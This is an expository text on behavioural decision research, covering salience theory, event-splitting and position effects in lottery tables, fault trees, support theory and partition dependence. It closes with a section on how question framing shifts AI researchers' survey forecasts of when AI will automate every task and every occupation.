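### Salience theory meets the same problem

In 2012 Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed *salience theory*, in which a state attracts attention when the options pay very different amounts in it. The theory ranks states with a salience function that has two properties:

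- A state becomes more salient when the gap between its payoffs widens in either direction, so £0 against £20 is more salient than £0 against £15.
- The same gap is less salient at higher amounts, so £100 against £110 is less salient than £0 against £10.

The most salient state has rank 1, and equally salient states share a rank. A state with probability p and rank k gets a weight proportional to p × δᵏ, where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities, and lower values shift weight toward the more salient states. Bordalo and colleagues put δ at about 0.7 for a typical person.

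In the original table of tickets, the column with £20 against £0 is the more salient. Its weight rises from 40% to about 49%, so A is worth 9.8 and B 7.7. When the wins overlap, the column where A pays nothing and B pays £15 is the most salient. A is then worth 8.3 and B 10.7, so salience theory predicts the same switch as regret theory. Loewenfeld and Zheng cite a proof by Herweg and Müller that, for choices between two options, the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory.

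Salience theory also predicts no event-splitting effect. When a column is split in two, both parts contain the same payoffs, so they have the same salience rank and their weights add up to the weight of the original column. But several teams that tested the theory by changing which payoffs occurred together also changed the number of columns.

One of these tests used the Allais choices. Suppose the riskier lottery offers a 33% chance of 125 and the safer one a 34% chance of 120, in an experimental currency. If one draw decides both so that their wins overlap as much as possible, the table needs three columns. If the lotteries are independent, it needs four, because each result of one can occur with each result of the other. The 125 then appears in two columns instead of one, and in one of them the safer lottery pays zero. According to salience theory, this contrast makes the riskier lottery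 more attractive, but the extra column could have the same effect even without the contrast.

In March 2021, Loewenfeld and Zheng gave 149 students in Beijing tables like these. Another 147 students got tables that always had five columns, with each payoff in the same number of columns and at the same probabilities. The five-column tables isolate the effect of juxtaposition. If the two effects are additive, the difference between the groups measures the effect of changing the columns. The figures below show by how many percentage points the frequency of the Allais pattern, minus that of the opposite pattern, rose when the lotteries became independent.

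| Riskier and safer lottery | Juxtaposition alone | Added by event-splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 125, or 34% chance of 120; otherwise 0 | +11 | +35 |
| 25% chance of 95, or 30% chance of 76; otherwise 5 | −1 | +26 |
| 30% chance of 145, or 40% chance of 104; otherwise 22 | −14 | +42 |
| All together | −1 | +34 |

Event-splitting had a large effect in all three pairs. Juxtaposition had a significant effect in the direction salience theory predicts when the top prize was 125, but a significant effect in the opposite direction when it was 145. Loewenfeld and Zheng had planned to analyse the pairs only together, and the average effect of juxtaposition across them was close to zero. The contrasts may have been less noticeable because five columns are harder to read than three or four.

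The other test had at most three columns, but its results are less clear. It used pairs of lotteries with the same average and variance but opposite skew. For example, one lottery pays 135 with a 64% chance and 60 otherwise, and the other pays 156 with a 36% chance and 81 otherwise. In 2020 Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and Mats Köster had found that more people chose the lottery with the rare high prize when that prize coincided with the other lottery's low prize, as salience theory predicts. That arrangement needs two columns, while the one in which the two high prizes coincide needs three. In the example, the third column makes the 135 and the 81 each appear twice, which should make the lottery that pays 135 more attractive.

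Loewenfeld and Zheng could not replicate this. In the more symmetric pairs, their students chose the lottery with the rare high prize 42% of the time when the table had two columns and 56% when it had three, the opposite of the original result. When both tables had three columns, the shares were 51% and 53%, so juxtaposition made no detectable difference. They attribute the reversal mainly to event-splitting, but the extra column seems to have helped the lottery that paid less in it, which cannot be explained by people giving more weight to repeated payoffs.

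Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster repeated their experiment in 2021, as did Christoph Ostermair, and both replications produced the original pattern. With event-splitting controlled for, neither showed the juxtaposition effect that salience theory predicts, and Ostermair found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Ostermair's registered plan (2021), *Investigating the empirical validity of salience theory while controlling for display format effects*, also includes a simpler way to avoid the confound, which is to give both lotteries three equally likely outcomes. One might pay 10, 6 or 0 and the other 9, 7 or 0. All six ways of pairing these outcomes fit into three columns, so an experimenter can change the contrasts without adding a column. Ostermair planned to show the same pairs again with a column split to favour the option that salience works against. Guhling and Römeis cite Ostermair's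 2025 article as further evidence that event-splitting can distort tests of salience theory.

These results count against the idea that people weigh states by comparing the payoffs in each column, but they don't rule out every effect of contrast. Nielsen, Sebald and Sorensen (2025), in *Testing for Salience Effects in Choices under Risk*, asked people to divide money between a risky and a safe investment. They varied how large the ratio between payoffs appeared while keeping the consequences economically equivalent. Their results, which don't depend on moving payoffs between columns, agreed with salience theory.

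### A salience model that allows splitting

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2015), in *Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance as Salience Effects*, had already proposed a version of the theory in which layout matters. In this version, people compare outcomes shown side by side, even if those outcomes have different probabilities and don't belong to the same state. For Birnbaum's lotteries G+ and G−, they compare $96 with $96, $14 with $90, and $12 with $12. Only the second pair differs, so it gets extra weight. With δ = 0.7, G+ is worth about 86.2 and the dominated G− about 87.4, and anyone with a δ below 19/21 (about 0.90) chooses G−. Splitting the branches changes which outcomes are side by side, so it can reverse the choice.

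Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster argue that their salience model fits better than the 1979 version of prospect theory in a variant where G− has a 55% chance of $96 and a 35% chance of $90. Birnbaum found that 61% of participants chose G− in this variant, although G+ dominates it, and the 1979 theory cannot explain that result. But the salience model predicts a preference for G− only if δ is below 0.69. At the usual estimate of 0.7, it very slightly favours G+.

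The model also does little to explain splitting effects in payoff tables. When an experimenter splits a column of a shared table in two, both parts contain the same pair of payoffs and so have the same salience. If tied ranks leave no gaps, as in the original theory, the weights of the two parts add up to the weight of the original column, and the predicted choice stays the same. The model therefore explains splitting effects only when the split creates new comparisons between payoffs.

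### Cutting a column once, twice and three times

Guhling and Römeis tested this kind of repetition. In September 2024 they gave 400 online participants 24 choices each, one of which was picked at random and played for real money. The width of each column matched its probability. Each person saw six pairs of lotteries in four layouts each, never the same pair twice in a row. Guhling and Römeis always split the column in which the safer option won. In two of the pairs, they split it once, twice and three times and left the parts next to each other.

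| Safer option, or riskier option | Column whole | Cut once | Cut twice | Cut three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of £9, or 30% chance of £25 | 57.3% | 72.5% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| 60% chance of £6, or 40% chance of £10 | 50.8% | 72.5% | 79.0% | 82.3% |

*The figures show how many people chose the safer option.*

Across all six pairs, Guhling and Römeis estimate that the first cut raised the share choosing the safer option by about 19.5 percentage points and the second by another 6 to 7. A third cut added little.

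Some people will have changed their choice by mistake, as in the tests of the Allais choices, but about 77% of those who chose differently after a single cut switched to the safer option. The clearest case is a choice between a 65% chance of £5 and a riskier 35% chance of £16, which was worth £2.35 more on average. The share choosing the safer option rose from 41% when the column was whole to 64% when it was cut once. Careless errors can pull both figures towards 50%, but they cannot turn a minority into a majority as long as people make them less than half the time.

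Humphrey suggested that people avoid zeros. Splitting the column in which B wins repeats A's losing payoff, which usually adds a zero to A's row. In one of the experiment's six pairs, however, the lowest payoff was £2, and a single split still raised the share choosing the safer option from 49% to 72%. Repeating a bad payoff may still matter, but that payoff doesn't have to be zero.

### A model that counts columns

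Guhling and Römeis propose a model that they call *position-adjusted reference utility*. For a table with n columns, the value of an option is

V = γ × [w₁v(x₁) + … + wₙv(xₙ)] + (1 − γ) × [v(x₁) + … + v(xₙ)]/n

where v is the value of money, γ is between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Each w depends on the column's probability and its position in the table. The second bracket is a simple average over the columns, which treats a column with a 1% chance like one with a 99% chance. Cutting a column therefore gives its payoffs more influence on the average.

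If position doesn't matter, each w is simply the column's probability, and the model becomes one that Kip Viscusi published in 1989. Take γ = 0.5 and let each pound have a value of 1. In the original table of tickets, the two options are worth

A: 0.5 × (0.4 × 20) + 0.5 × (20 + 0)/2 = 4 + 5 = 9

B: 0.5 × (0.6 × 15) + 0.5 × (0 + 15)/2 = 4.5 + 3.75 = 8.25

After one cut in the column where B wins, they are worth

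A: 4 + 0.5 × (20 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 7.33

B: 4.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 15 + 15)/3 = 9.5

The preference changes from A to B. A loses 1.67 because its zero now appears twice, and B gains 1.25 because its £15 does. Further cuts help B less and less:

| Column in which B wins | Value of A | Value of B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 9.00 | 8.25 | −0.75 |
| Cut once | 7.33 | 9.50 | +2.17 |
| Cut twice | 6.50 | 10.13 | +3.63 |
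| Cut three times | 6.00 | 10.50 | +4.50 |

The model therefore predicts the shrinking effects in the experiment. With these settings, however, it predicts the wrong starting preference. Guhling and Römeis included this same pair of lotteries, and 67% of people chose B when the columns were in this order and neither was cut. With values in pounds, the model puts B ahead from the start only if γ is above about 0.71. Guhling and Römeis tested the directions of the model's predictions but didn't estimate γ.

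Like TAX, the model never values a lottery above its best prize. It also never ranks an option above one that pays more in every column, because it applies the same column weights to both options.

Loewenfeld and Zheng point out that cutting a column changes both the number of columns and the probability shown on each. People might be counting columns, as the model assumes, or overweighting small probabilities, as in the 1979 version of prospect theory without its editing stage. The experiments so far don't separate these explanations. The 2026 results fit counting fairly well, since cutting a 55% column into very unequal parts of 10% and 45% worked about as well as cutting other columns in half.

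### Where the extra column goes

An extra column also needs a place in the table. Guhling and Römeis assume that people who read from left to right give more weight to what they see first. In their model, moving a column to the right lowers its weight w, while cutting it without moving the parts leaves their total weight unchanged. One formula with both properties gives a column running from a to b, on a scale where the whole table runs from 0 to 1, the weight

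w = (1 − a)^α − (1 − b)^α, with α > 1.

With α = 2, a column covering the first 60% of the table has a weight of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If half of it moves to the far right, the two parts have weights of 0.51 and 0.09, which sum to 0.60. For the £20 and £15 lotteries, with γ = 0.5 and B's winning column on the left, B leads by 3.45 before any cut and by 6.37 after one. If the experimenter also moves half of B's column to the far right, the lead falls to 2.17, so the move more than cancels the effect of the cut.

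The experiment found a much weaker effect than that. In three of the pairs, people saw the safer option's winning column whole on either side of the table, then split in place, then split with one part moved to the far right.

| Safer option, or riskier option | Whole, on the right | Whole, on the left | Cut in place | Cut, one part moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of £15, or 40% chance of £20 | 67% | 69% | 86% | 84% |
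| 55% chance of £10, or 45% chance of £13; otherwise £2 | 44% | 49% | 72% | 64% |
| 65% chance of £5, or 35% chance of £16 | 40% | 41% | 64% | 60% |

Putting a whole column on the left helped only slightly, and none of the three differences was significant at the 5% level. Moving part of a cut column had a clearer effect, lowering the share choosing the safer option from 73.8% to 69.3% over the three pairs together. The drop was largest where the moved part was 45 of the column's 55 percentage points. The drop in the £15 and £20 pair could be due to chance.

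Guhling and Römeis put the effect of position at a reduction of about 9 percentage points, but this figure measures something different from the 19.5 points for the first cut. It comes from a regression on people who changed their choice, and estimates how much less likely they were to switch to the safer option if the whole column moved to the right. A regression on all 9,600 choices, including those from uncut tables, gives a reduction of 3.4 points in the share choosing the safer option.

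In the last pair, with £18 against £23, Guhling and Römeis cut and moved the column at the same time. The share choosing the safer option rose from 50% to 75% after one cut, and to 81% after a second cut with one part on the far right. With a third cut and two parts on the far right, it fell to 76%. If people only counted columns, the third cut should have raised the share or left it unchanged. The fall is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it comes from one pair of lotteries, so it is weak evidence that the effect of moving a part can outweigh the effect of cutting.

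Position also matters for tests of regret and salience. In the three-column tables with tickets, B's £15 is on the left when the wins overlap and on the right when they don't, so even tables with matching columns can differ in where the payoffs appear. Loewenfeld and Zheng avoided this problem by randomizing the column order for each person.

As a real-world example, Guhling and Römeis describe a bicycle insurance offer that lists several kinds of theft separately. Their results suggest that such a list could make the insurance more attractive, especially if the listed risks come early. But a customer can also decide to buy nothing, which the participants could not do, and the list may mention risks the customer had not thought of. The experiment also cannot show whether the effect of position comes from reading order, because Guhling and Römeis did not track where people looked, and 392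 of their 400 participants had a native language that reads from left to right.

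## Fault trees and the number of listed causes

The payoff tables gave a probability for every column, but an engineer assessing a new kind of plant has no such figures and must judge how likely each failure is. Many engineers organise these judgements in a fault tree, which branches from one failure into its possible causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, point out that such an analysis looks objective but depends on which branches someone chose to draw. One of their examples was nuclear power, which was then too new to be judged by its record.

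### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many each branch caused. Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches. One tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, while the other left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

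When a fault tree omits a cause such as ignition failure, the delays from that cause belong under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of delays to that category and another 39% to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students whose tree omitted those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems". They attributed only around 15%, about double the full-tree figure, and assigned most of the rest to the three systems still listed.

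A second experiment gave the same result and also found that people given a shortened tree thought starting failures less likely overall. Leaving out causes can therefore lower the estimated risk of the whole system, as well as change how people divide that risk among the causes. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

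Fischhoff and colleagues also changed the tree without removing any causes. A cause seemed more important when they drew it as two branches instead of one, much as an outcome gains influence when a payoff table repeats it. Adding detail under the branches had only small effects.

Slovic and colleagues explain the missing-branch result by *availability*, the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Students who don't see the word "ignition" may not think of ignition faults at all. On two other explanations, students given the full and shortened trees are not really answering the same question. The categories may be ambiguous, so that a student with no branch for the starting system counts a faulty starter as a battery problem. Or the student may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, and so take a missing branch as evidence that the cause is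 rare. Russo and Kolzow tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (1994). They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately recorded which causes people could think of. They identified availability as the broad threat to such estimates. But availability does not easily explain why added detail has only a weak effect, because a longer list of specific faults should also bring more of them to mind.

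### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned the idea that descriptions bring evidence to mind into a general account of judged probability. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has a *support* s(A), a number for how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

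P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Naming the parts of an event, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those possibilities more vivid. If A consists of the parts A₁ and A₂, the theory therefore assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose "an electrical fault" has a support of 3 and "some other fault" a support of 7. The judged probability of an electrical fault is then 3/10, or 30%. If the question instead lists a flat battery, a bad ignition coil and other electrical faults, their supports might be 2, 1 and 1.5, which total 4.5. The judged probability of an electrical fault rises to 4.5/11.5, or 39%. If the question leaves "an electrical fault" whole but divides "some other fault" into specific causes, and this raises the support for other faults from 7 to 10, the judged probability of an electrical fault falls to 3/13,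 or 23%.

Tversky and Koehler confirmed both predictions. In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to a given cause. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. This pattern, in which the estimate for the whole is lower than the sum of the estimates for its parts, is called *subadditivity*. It was weaker when people estimated what share of all deaths each cause accounted for, with 56% for the whole and a total of 67% for the parts.

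The results for the car tree with missing branches fit the theory well. Moving three named systems into "all other problems" combines them under one description, which has less support than the three names did.

The formula also implies that the probabilities of two complementary events add up to 100%, because P(A, B) and P(B, A) share the same denominator. Tversky and Koehler's data agreed with this, but in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that some pairs of estimates added up to more than 100% and others to less. They proposed an extended theory in which evidence can affect the two sides unequally.

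A more direct problem is that unpacking sometimes lowers an estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared a general description, such as death from disease, with descriptions that gave examples followed by "or any other disease". Typical examples, such as heart disease and cancer, made no difference, but unusual ones, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, lowered the estimate even though the descriptions covered the same event. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people interpret a general description through its typical cases, so unusual examples would draw attention away from the cases that make the event likely. Support theory needs revision to allow for this, since it assumes that naming parts can add support but not remove it.

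### A pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about seven candidates might give each a one-in-seven chance of winning. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich call this default an *ignorance prior*. It depends on how the possible outcomes are partitioned, and in 2003 they showed that the grammar of a question can suggest one partition or another. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) describes the original experiments in detail.

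Fox and Rottenstreich asked some of their 94 participants for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. They also used similar pairs of questions about a lacrosse title and about which company's shares would rise the most. Across the three pairs, 49% of answers to the wording that suggests more possibilities matched the equal share (one in seven for the weather), compared with 19% of answers to the two-possibility wording.

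To rule out the possibility that the many-way wording makes any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday. An equal share for each day gives 5/7, which is more than a half. This time the average estimate was higher with the many-way wording, at 72% against 61%.

The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. In another experiment, 73 people read that a company would hire 10 of 100 applicants, and saw part of a recommendation letter describing one of them as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chance of an offer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the many-way wording. Finally, 144 people chose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors rose more than any other stock in the Dow Jones index. With the two-way wording,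 23% chose the bet, compared with 11% with the many-way wording, a difference that was only just significant in a one-sided test.

Professional analysts commonly divide all the possibilities into a set of events and ask an expert for the probability of each. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) propose that the expert starts by giving every event the same probability and then adjusts too little for what they know. In two of their five studies, they found *partition dependence*, meaning that the analyst's choice of partition biased the answers, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. In two others, they found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject.

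A linear model, similar to one that Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use, shows how the pull works. Suppose a person gives equal shares a weight of 0.4 and their own belief a weight of 0.6:

P = 0.4 × (listed parts of the event / all listed parts) + 0.6 × belief

If the person believes that an event has a 10% chance, the model predicts these answers:

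| What the list contains | Calculation | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| The event and its complement | 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 0.10 | 0.26 |
| The event in four parts, and its complement | 0.4 × 4/5 + 0.6 × 0.10 | 0.38 |
| The event, and its complement in four parts | 0.4 × 1/5 + 0.6 × 0.10 | 0.14 |

The person's belief is the same in every row. A longer list doesn't always improve the answer. Splitting the complement into nine parts makes the event's equal share 10% and the answer exactly right, but splitting it into more parts pushes the answer below 10%.

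Support theory and the linear model both predict that listing more parts raises an estimate, but for different reasons. In support theory, the estimate rises only if naming the parts makes the event seem better supported. In the linear model, listing a part separately raises the total even if it brings nothing new to mind. Dividing a quantity into ranges helps to distinguish the two explanations, because a range such as "between 1,000 and 2,000" is unambiguous and splitting it at 1,500 hardly reminds anyone of a forgotten cause. Fox and Clemen conclude that availability, ambiguity and *demand effects* (people answering as they think the experimenter wants) cannot fully account for partition dependence.

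Equal shares cannot fully account for the car study either. In the full tree, the four categories that should fall under "all other problems" in the shortened tree make up 4/7 of the list and received 46.8%. With a weight of 0.4 on equal shares, the underlying belief must be about 40%, since 0.4 × 4/7 + 0.6 × 0.40 is about 0.468. In the shortened tree, "all other problems" is one category of four, so the model predicts 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 0.40, or 34%. The students gave it around 15%. Students with the full tree put only 7.8% under "all other problems", where an equal share is 14.3%, so the weight cannot exceed about 0.55 without making their underlying belief negative. Even at that weight, the prediction is 29%. Students probably leaned towards equal shares and also forgot causes that weren't listed.

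The pull also occurs in tasks that don't involve probability. In an experiment in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, members of a liberal arts college decided how to divide financial aid among income brackets. They gave more to poorer households, but the total for households with incomes up to $75,000 depended heavily on how the form divided incomes into brackets. Not knowing what will happen cannot explain this, so part of the effect may be a general habit of spreading things evenly over a list. Respondents may also have taken the brackets as a hint about which distinctions the college thought important.

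### A replication with 603 people

Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's five studies with American adults recruited online, after preregistering their hypotheses and analyses. They changed the stock to IBM and the lacrosse team to Michigan, and told participants that seven teams were competing. Each person answered all the questions, either in the two-way wording (300 people) or in the many-way wording (303 people).

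| Event | Equal share: two-way, many-way | Average estimate: two-way | Average estimate: many-way | Implied weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins the title | 50%, 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50%, 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.47 |
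| The applicant gets an offer | 50%, 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five differences were in the predicted direction, but the effect for the stock question was not reliable. The result for the lacrosse title was significant in a test that compares ranks but not in one that compares averages. The effect on the choice between $10 and the stock bet did not replicate, with 21.0% taking the bet in the two-way wording and 23.8% in the many-way wording. Most effects were smaller than the originals.

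Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies showed the effect. They acknowledge that this count depends on a decision they made after seeing the data. One study included the weather, lacrosse and stock questions, and their plan hadn't said how many of the three had to show the effect for the study to count as a success.

The last column of the table uses the linear model to calculate weights from their results, dividing the gap between the two average estimates by the gap between the two equal shares. The weights range from 0.04 to 0.47, so no single figure would suit every question, and the 0.4 in the worked example is towards the high end.

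A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that people ignored equal shares. The calculation assumes that everyone adopted the partition the wording suggested, and many people clearly didn't. With the two-way wording of the Sunday question, 19% answered within five points of a half, while 34% answered within five points of one in seven, presumably because they had counted the days for themselves. On the stock question, about 41% answered between 0% and 8% whichever wording they read, perhaps because the number of competing stocks was obvious either way.

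Ding and Feldman suggest instead that financial questions may work differently from everyday ones. Their data can't settle this, because both failures involved the same stock. Among people who answered the stock question first, the averages were 21.9% and 13.9%, but the difference was significant in only one of two tests at the stricter threshold set for this analysis. In the failed choice study, nobody could win the $50, whereas in the original, Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to their choices.

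The replication is also relevant to support theory, because Ding and Feldman asked both for the probability that each event would happen and for the probability that it would not. The two answers generally added up to about 100%, as the theory requires. The exception was again the stock question in its many-way wording, where the averages were 18.0% and 75.5%, which add up to only 93.5%.

### Experts and markets

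Greater knowledge reduced the bias in Fox and Clemen's studies, yet their fifth study found it among leading experts in decision analysis. Those experts know a great deal about eliciting probabilities, but not necessarily about the event they were judging. The mechanics are stronger evidence that the bias persists in people who know the subject, because they were judging failures in their own trade. However, they may have been forgetting unlisted causes as well as tending to divide probability equally among the listed ones.

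Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, tested whether markets correct the bias. Markets might do so because a trader who notices that the parts of an event cost more than the whole can profit by selling the parts. The researchers used prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays out if an event occurs can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. They found partition dependence in a two-hour laboratory market and in a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football that ran for several weeks. Prices in existing markets for economic statistics and horse races showed a similar pattern. The existing markets are weaker evidence because their organisers had not chosen the categories at random, and prices there can be closer to equal for other reasons, such as a liking for long shots.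 Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no rival explanation fits all four sets of results.

### What an analyst can do about it

An analyst can ask about the same event under several partitions. If the answers differ, the list has influenced them, and the expert can reconsider. The analyst can also use the model to correct the answers. In the worked example, the answers of 0.38 and 0.14 differ by 0.24 and the two equal shares differ by 0.60, so the weight on equal shares is 0.24/0.60, or 0.4. Removing the effect of equal shares from the lower answer gives (0.14 − 0.4 × 0.2)/0.6, which is 0.10, the expert's actual belief. Averaging the two answers would give 0.26. The correction works only if the expert doesn't repeat the first answer from memory, so it may be better to give each partition to a different group. The analyst must also estimate the weight separately for each question, because it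 varied so much in the replication.

Clemen and Ulu propose a method based on *interior additivity*. A person's judgements have this property if adding a given part to an event always raises its judged probability by the same amount, whatever the event already includes, as long as the enlarged event does not cover every possibility. The linear model has this property when every question offers two categories, because the equal share is then always a half and cancels when one answer is subtracted from another.

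Suppose an expert judges next year's sales of a product, which fall into one of four neighbouring ranges, A to D. The model gives these figures, again with a weight of 0.4 on equal shares:

| Range | Belief | Answer when all four are listed | Difference between two-way answers | Rescaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 16% | "A or B" 38% − "B" 32% = 6 | 10% |
| B | 20% | 22% | "A or B" 38% − "A" 26% = 12 | 20% |
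| C | 30% | 28% | "C or D" 62% − "D" 44% = 18 | 30% |
| D | 40% | 34% | "C or D" 62% − "C" 38% = 24 | 40% |

The differences add up to 60, and the analyst can divide each by 0.60 to recover the expert's beliefs without knowing the weight in advance. The method suits quantities such as sales because the analyst can describe "A or B" as one wider range. If the question named A and B separately, the expert might think of three categories instead of two, and the pull would no longer cancel out.

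Clemen and Ulu call their evidence for the method preliminary. The method also magnifies random errors, because it subtracts one answer from another. Suppose each answer has a typical random error of 5 points, independent of the others. The difference between two answers is then typically off by about 7 points, and rescaling increases this to almost 12. The direct answer for range A is 6 points too high on average, so with its own random error it is typically off by about 8. The correction would therefore make a single expert's estimate less accurate. Averaging across experts reduces random errors but not a bias that everyone shares, so with ten experts the typical error is under 4 points with the correction and about 6 without it.

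People can also be asked for a lower and an upper probability, so that those who know little can give a wide range instead of assigning each outcome an equal share. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training still showed partition dependence in both their lower and upper probabilities.

Under the linear model, equal shares do no harm if the expert considers the categories equally likely. The analyst could therefore also let the expert draw the boundaries, by asking for the sales figures that divide the possibilities into four equally likely ranges. However, people tend to set such boundaries too close together. Slovic and colleagues report that when people choose limits they are 98% sure contain the true value, between 20% and 50% of true values fall outside them.

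## Forecasts about AI that depend on the question

It may take decades to check forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work, or of whether AI will cause human extinction. In the meantime people rely on surveys, and the answers depend heavily on the question asked. Some pairs of questions about AI differ only in wording, while others ask about different events, so their correct answers may differ.

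### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023. All had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

Of these, 1,714 estimated when AI would reach *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when *full automation of labour* would arrive, meaning that machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Under both definitions, respondents were to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

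| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, analysed 1,580 of them and published the results in September 2026. The gap is under sixty years for the first time, but according to Portfolio the researchers still don't know why it is so large.

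An occupation is a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The chance of full automation by a given year must therefore be at least as high as the chance of high-level machine intelligence by that year. The 2023 forecasts break this rule at the 50% mark and also at the 10% mark, which they reach in 2027 for every task but only in 2037 for every occupation.

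The answers about tasks contain a smaller conflict. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, three years longer than they expected it to take to do every task. They could defend this order, because no human worker has solved such problems, so a machine might outdo people at everything people can do and still fail at them.

Grace and colleagues write that the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations would seem to be a framing effect insofar as both questions refer to the same event. They then list reasons to doubt that the wording of the definitions explains the whole gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a collapse in research funding could therefore give a later date for occupations without disagreeing with people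 who gave an earlier date for tasks.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains little. Interpolating linearly between the task forecasts for 2027 and 2047 gives about a 30% chance of automating every task by 2037, while the forecast for every occupation by 2037 is 10%. Suppose that a major disruption would rule out automation in that period, and that it is equally likely however fast AI advances. To lower their forecast from 30% to 10%, respondents would have to think science had only a one-in-three chance of reaching 2037 without such a disruption.

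The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question about all occupations, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing, mathematics or science. Full automation includes the last occupation to be automated, so these people had just thought about what could delay it. In support theory, naming an obstacle adds support to "not yet". People asked about all tasks had instead considered a few narrower ones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, most of which respondents expected machines to be able to do within ten years.

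People may also have understood the definitions differently. Based on their testing of the questions, Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have included physical work under "occupations" but not under "tasks", or, despite the instruction, given the date when employers would actually replace people.

The two questions therefore differ in their instructions, examples and perhaps meaning, as well as their wording. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving both groups the same instructions and examples. Asking the same people both questions would also show whether they regard the two as one event. Without such a test, the gap mainly shows that "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is too simple a summary of a survey in which the other group gave a date 69 years later. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers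 to both questions, which puts the 50% date for the 2023 survey at 2073. That date is a sensible compromise if the questions are about the same event, but otherwise it isn't a forecast of either event.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts also varied how people stated their forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent used the same format for the whole survey.

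These formats are two ways of asking the same question. If F(t) is the chance a person gives to reaching the milestone within t years, the person states F(10), F(20) and F(50) in one format, and the values of t at which F(t) is 10%, 50% and 90% in the other. All six answers are points on one curve, and the milestone is defined the same way in both formats.

The two groups' answers still differed widely. In 2023, the group given fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the group given fixed years forecast a 50% chance within 34 years. Only the first group therefore thought it more likely than not that machines would do every task within 25 years. AI Impacts had found a difference in the same direction in its earlier surveys.

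Nobody knows the cause. People who see "50 years" in the question may take it as a reasonable time to wait. A tendency to give each period the same probability can't be the whole explanation. The three years in the question create four periods, and giving each a 25% chance would put the 50% date at 20 years, well short of 34.

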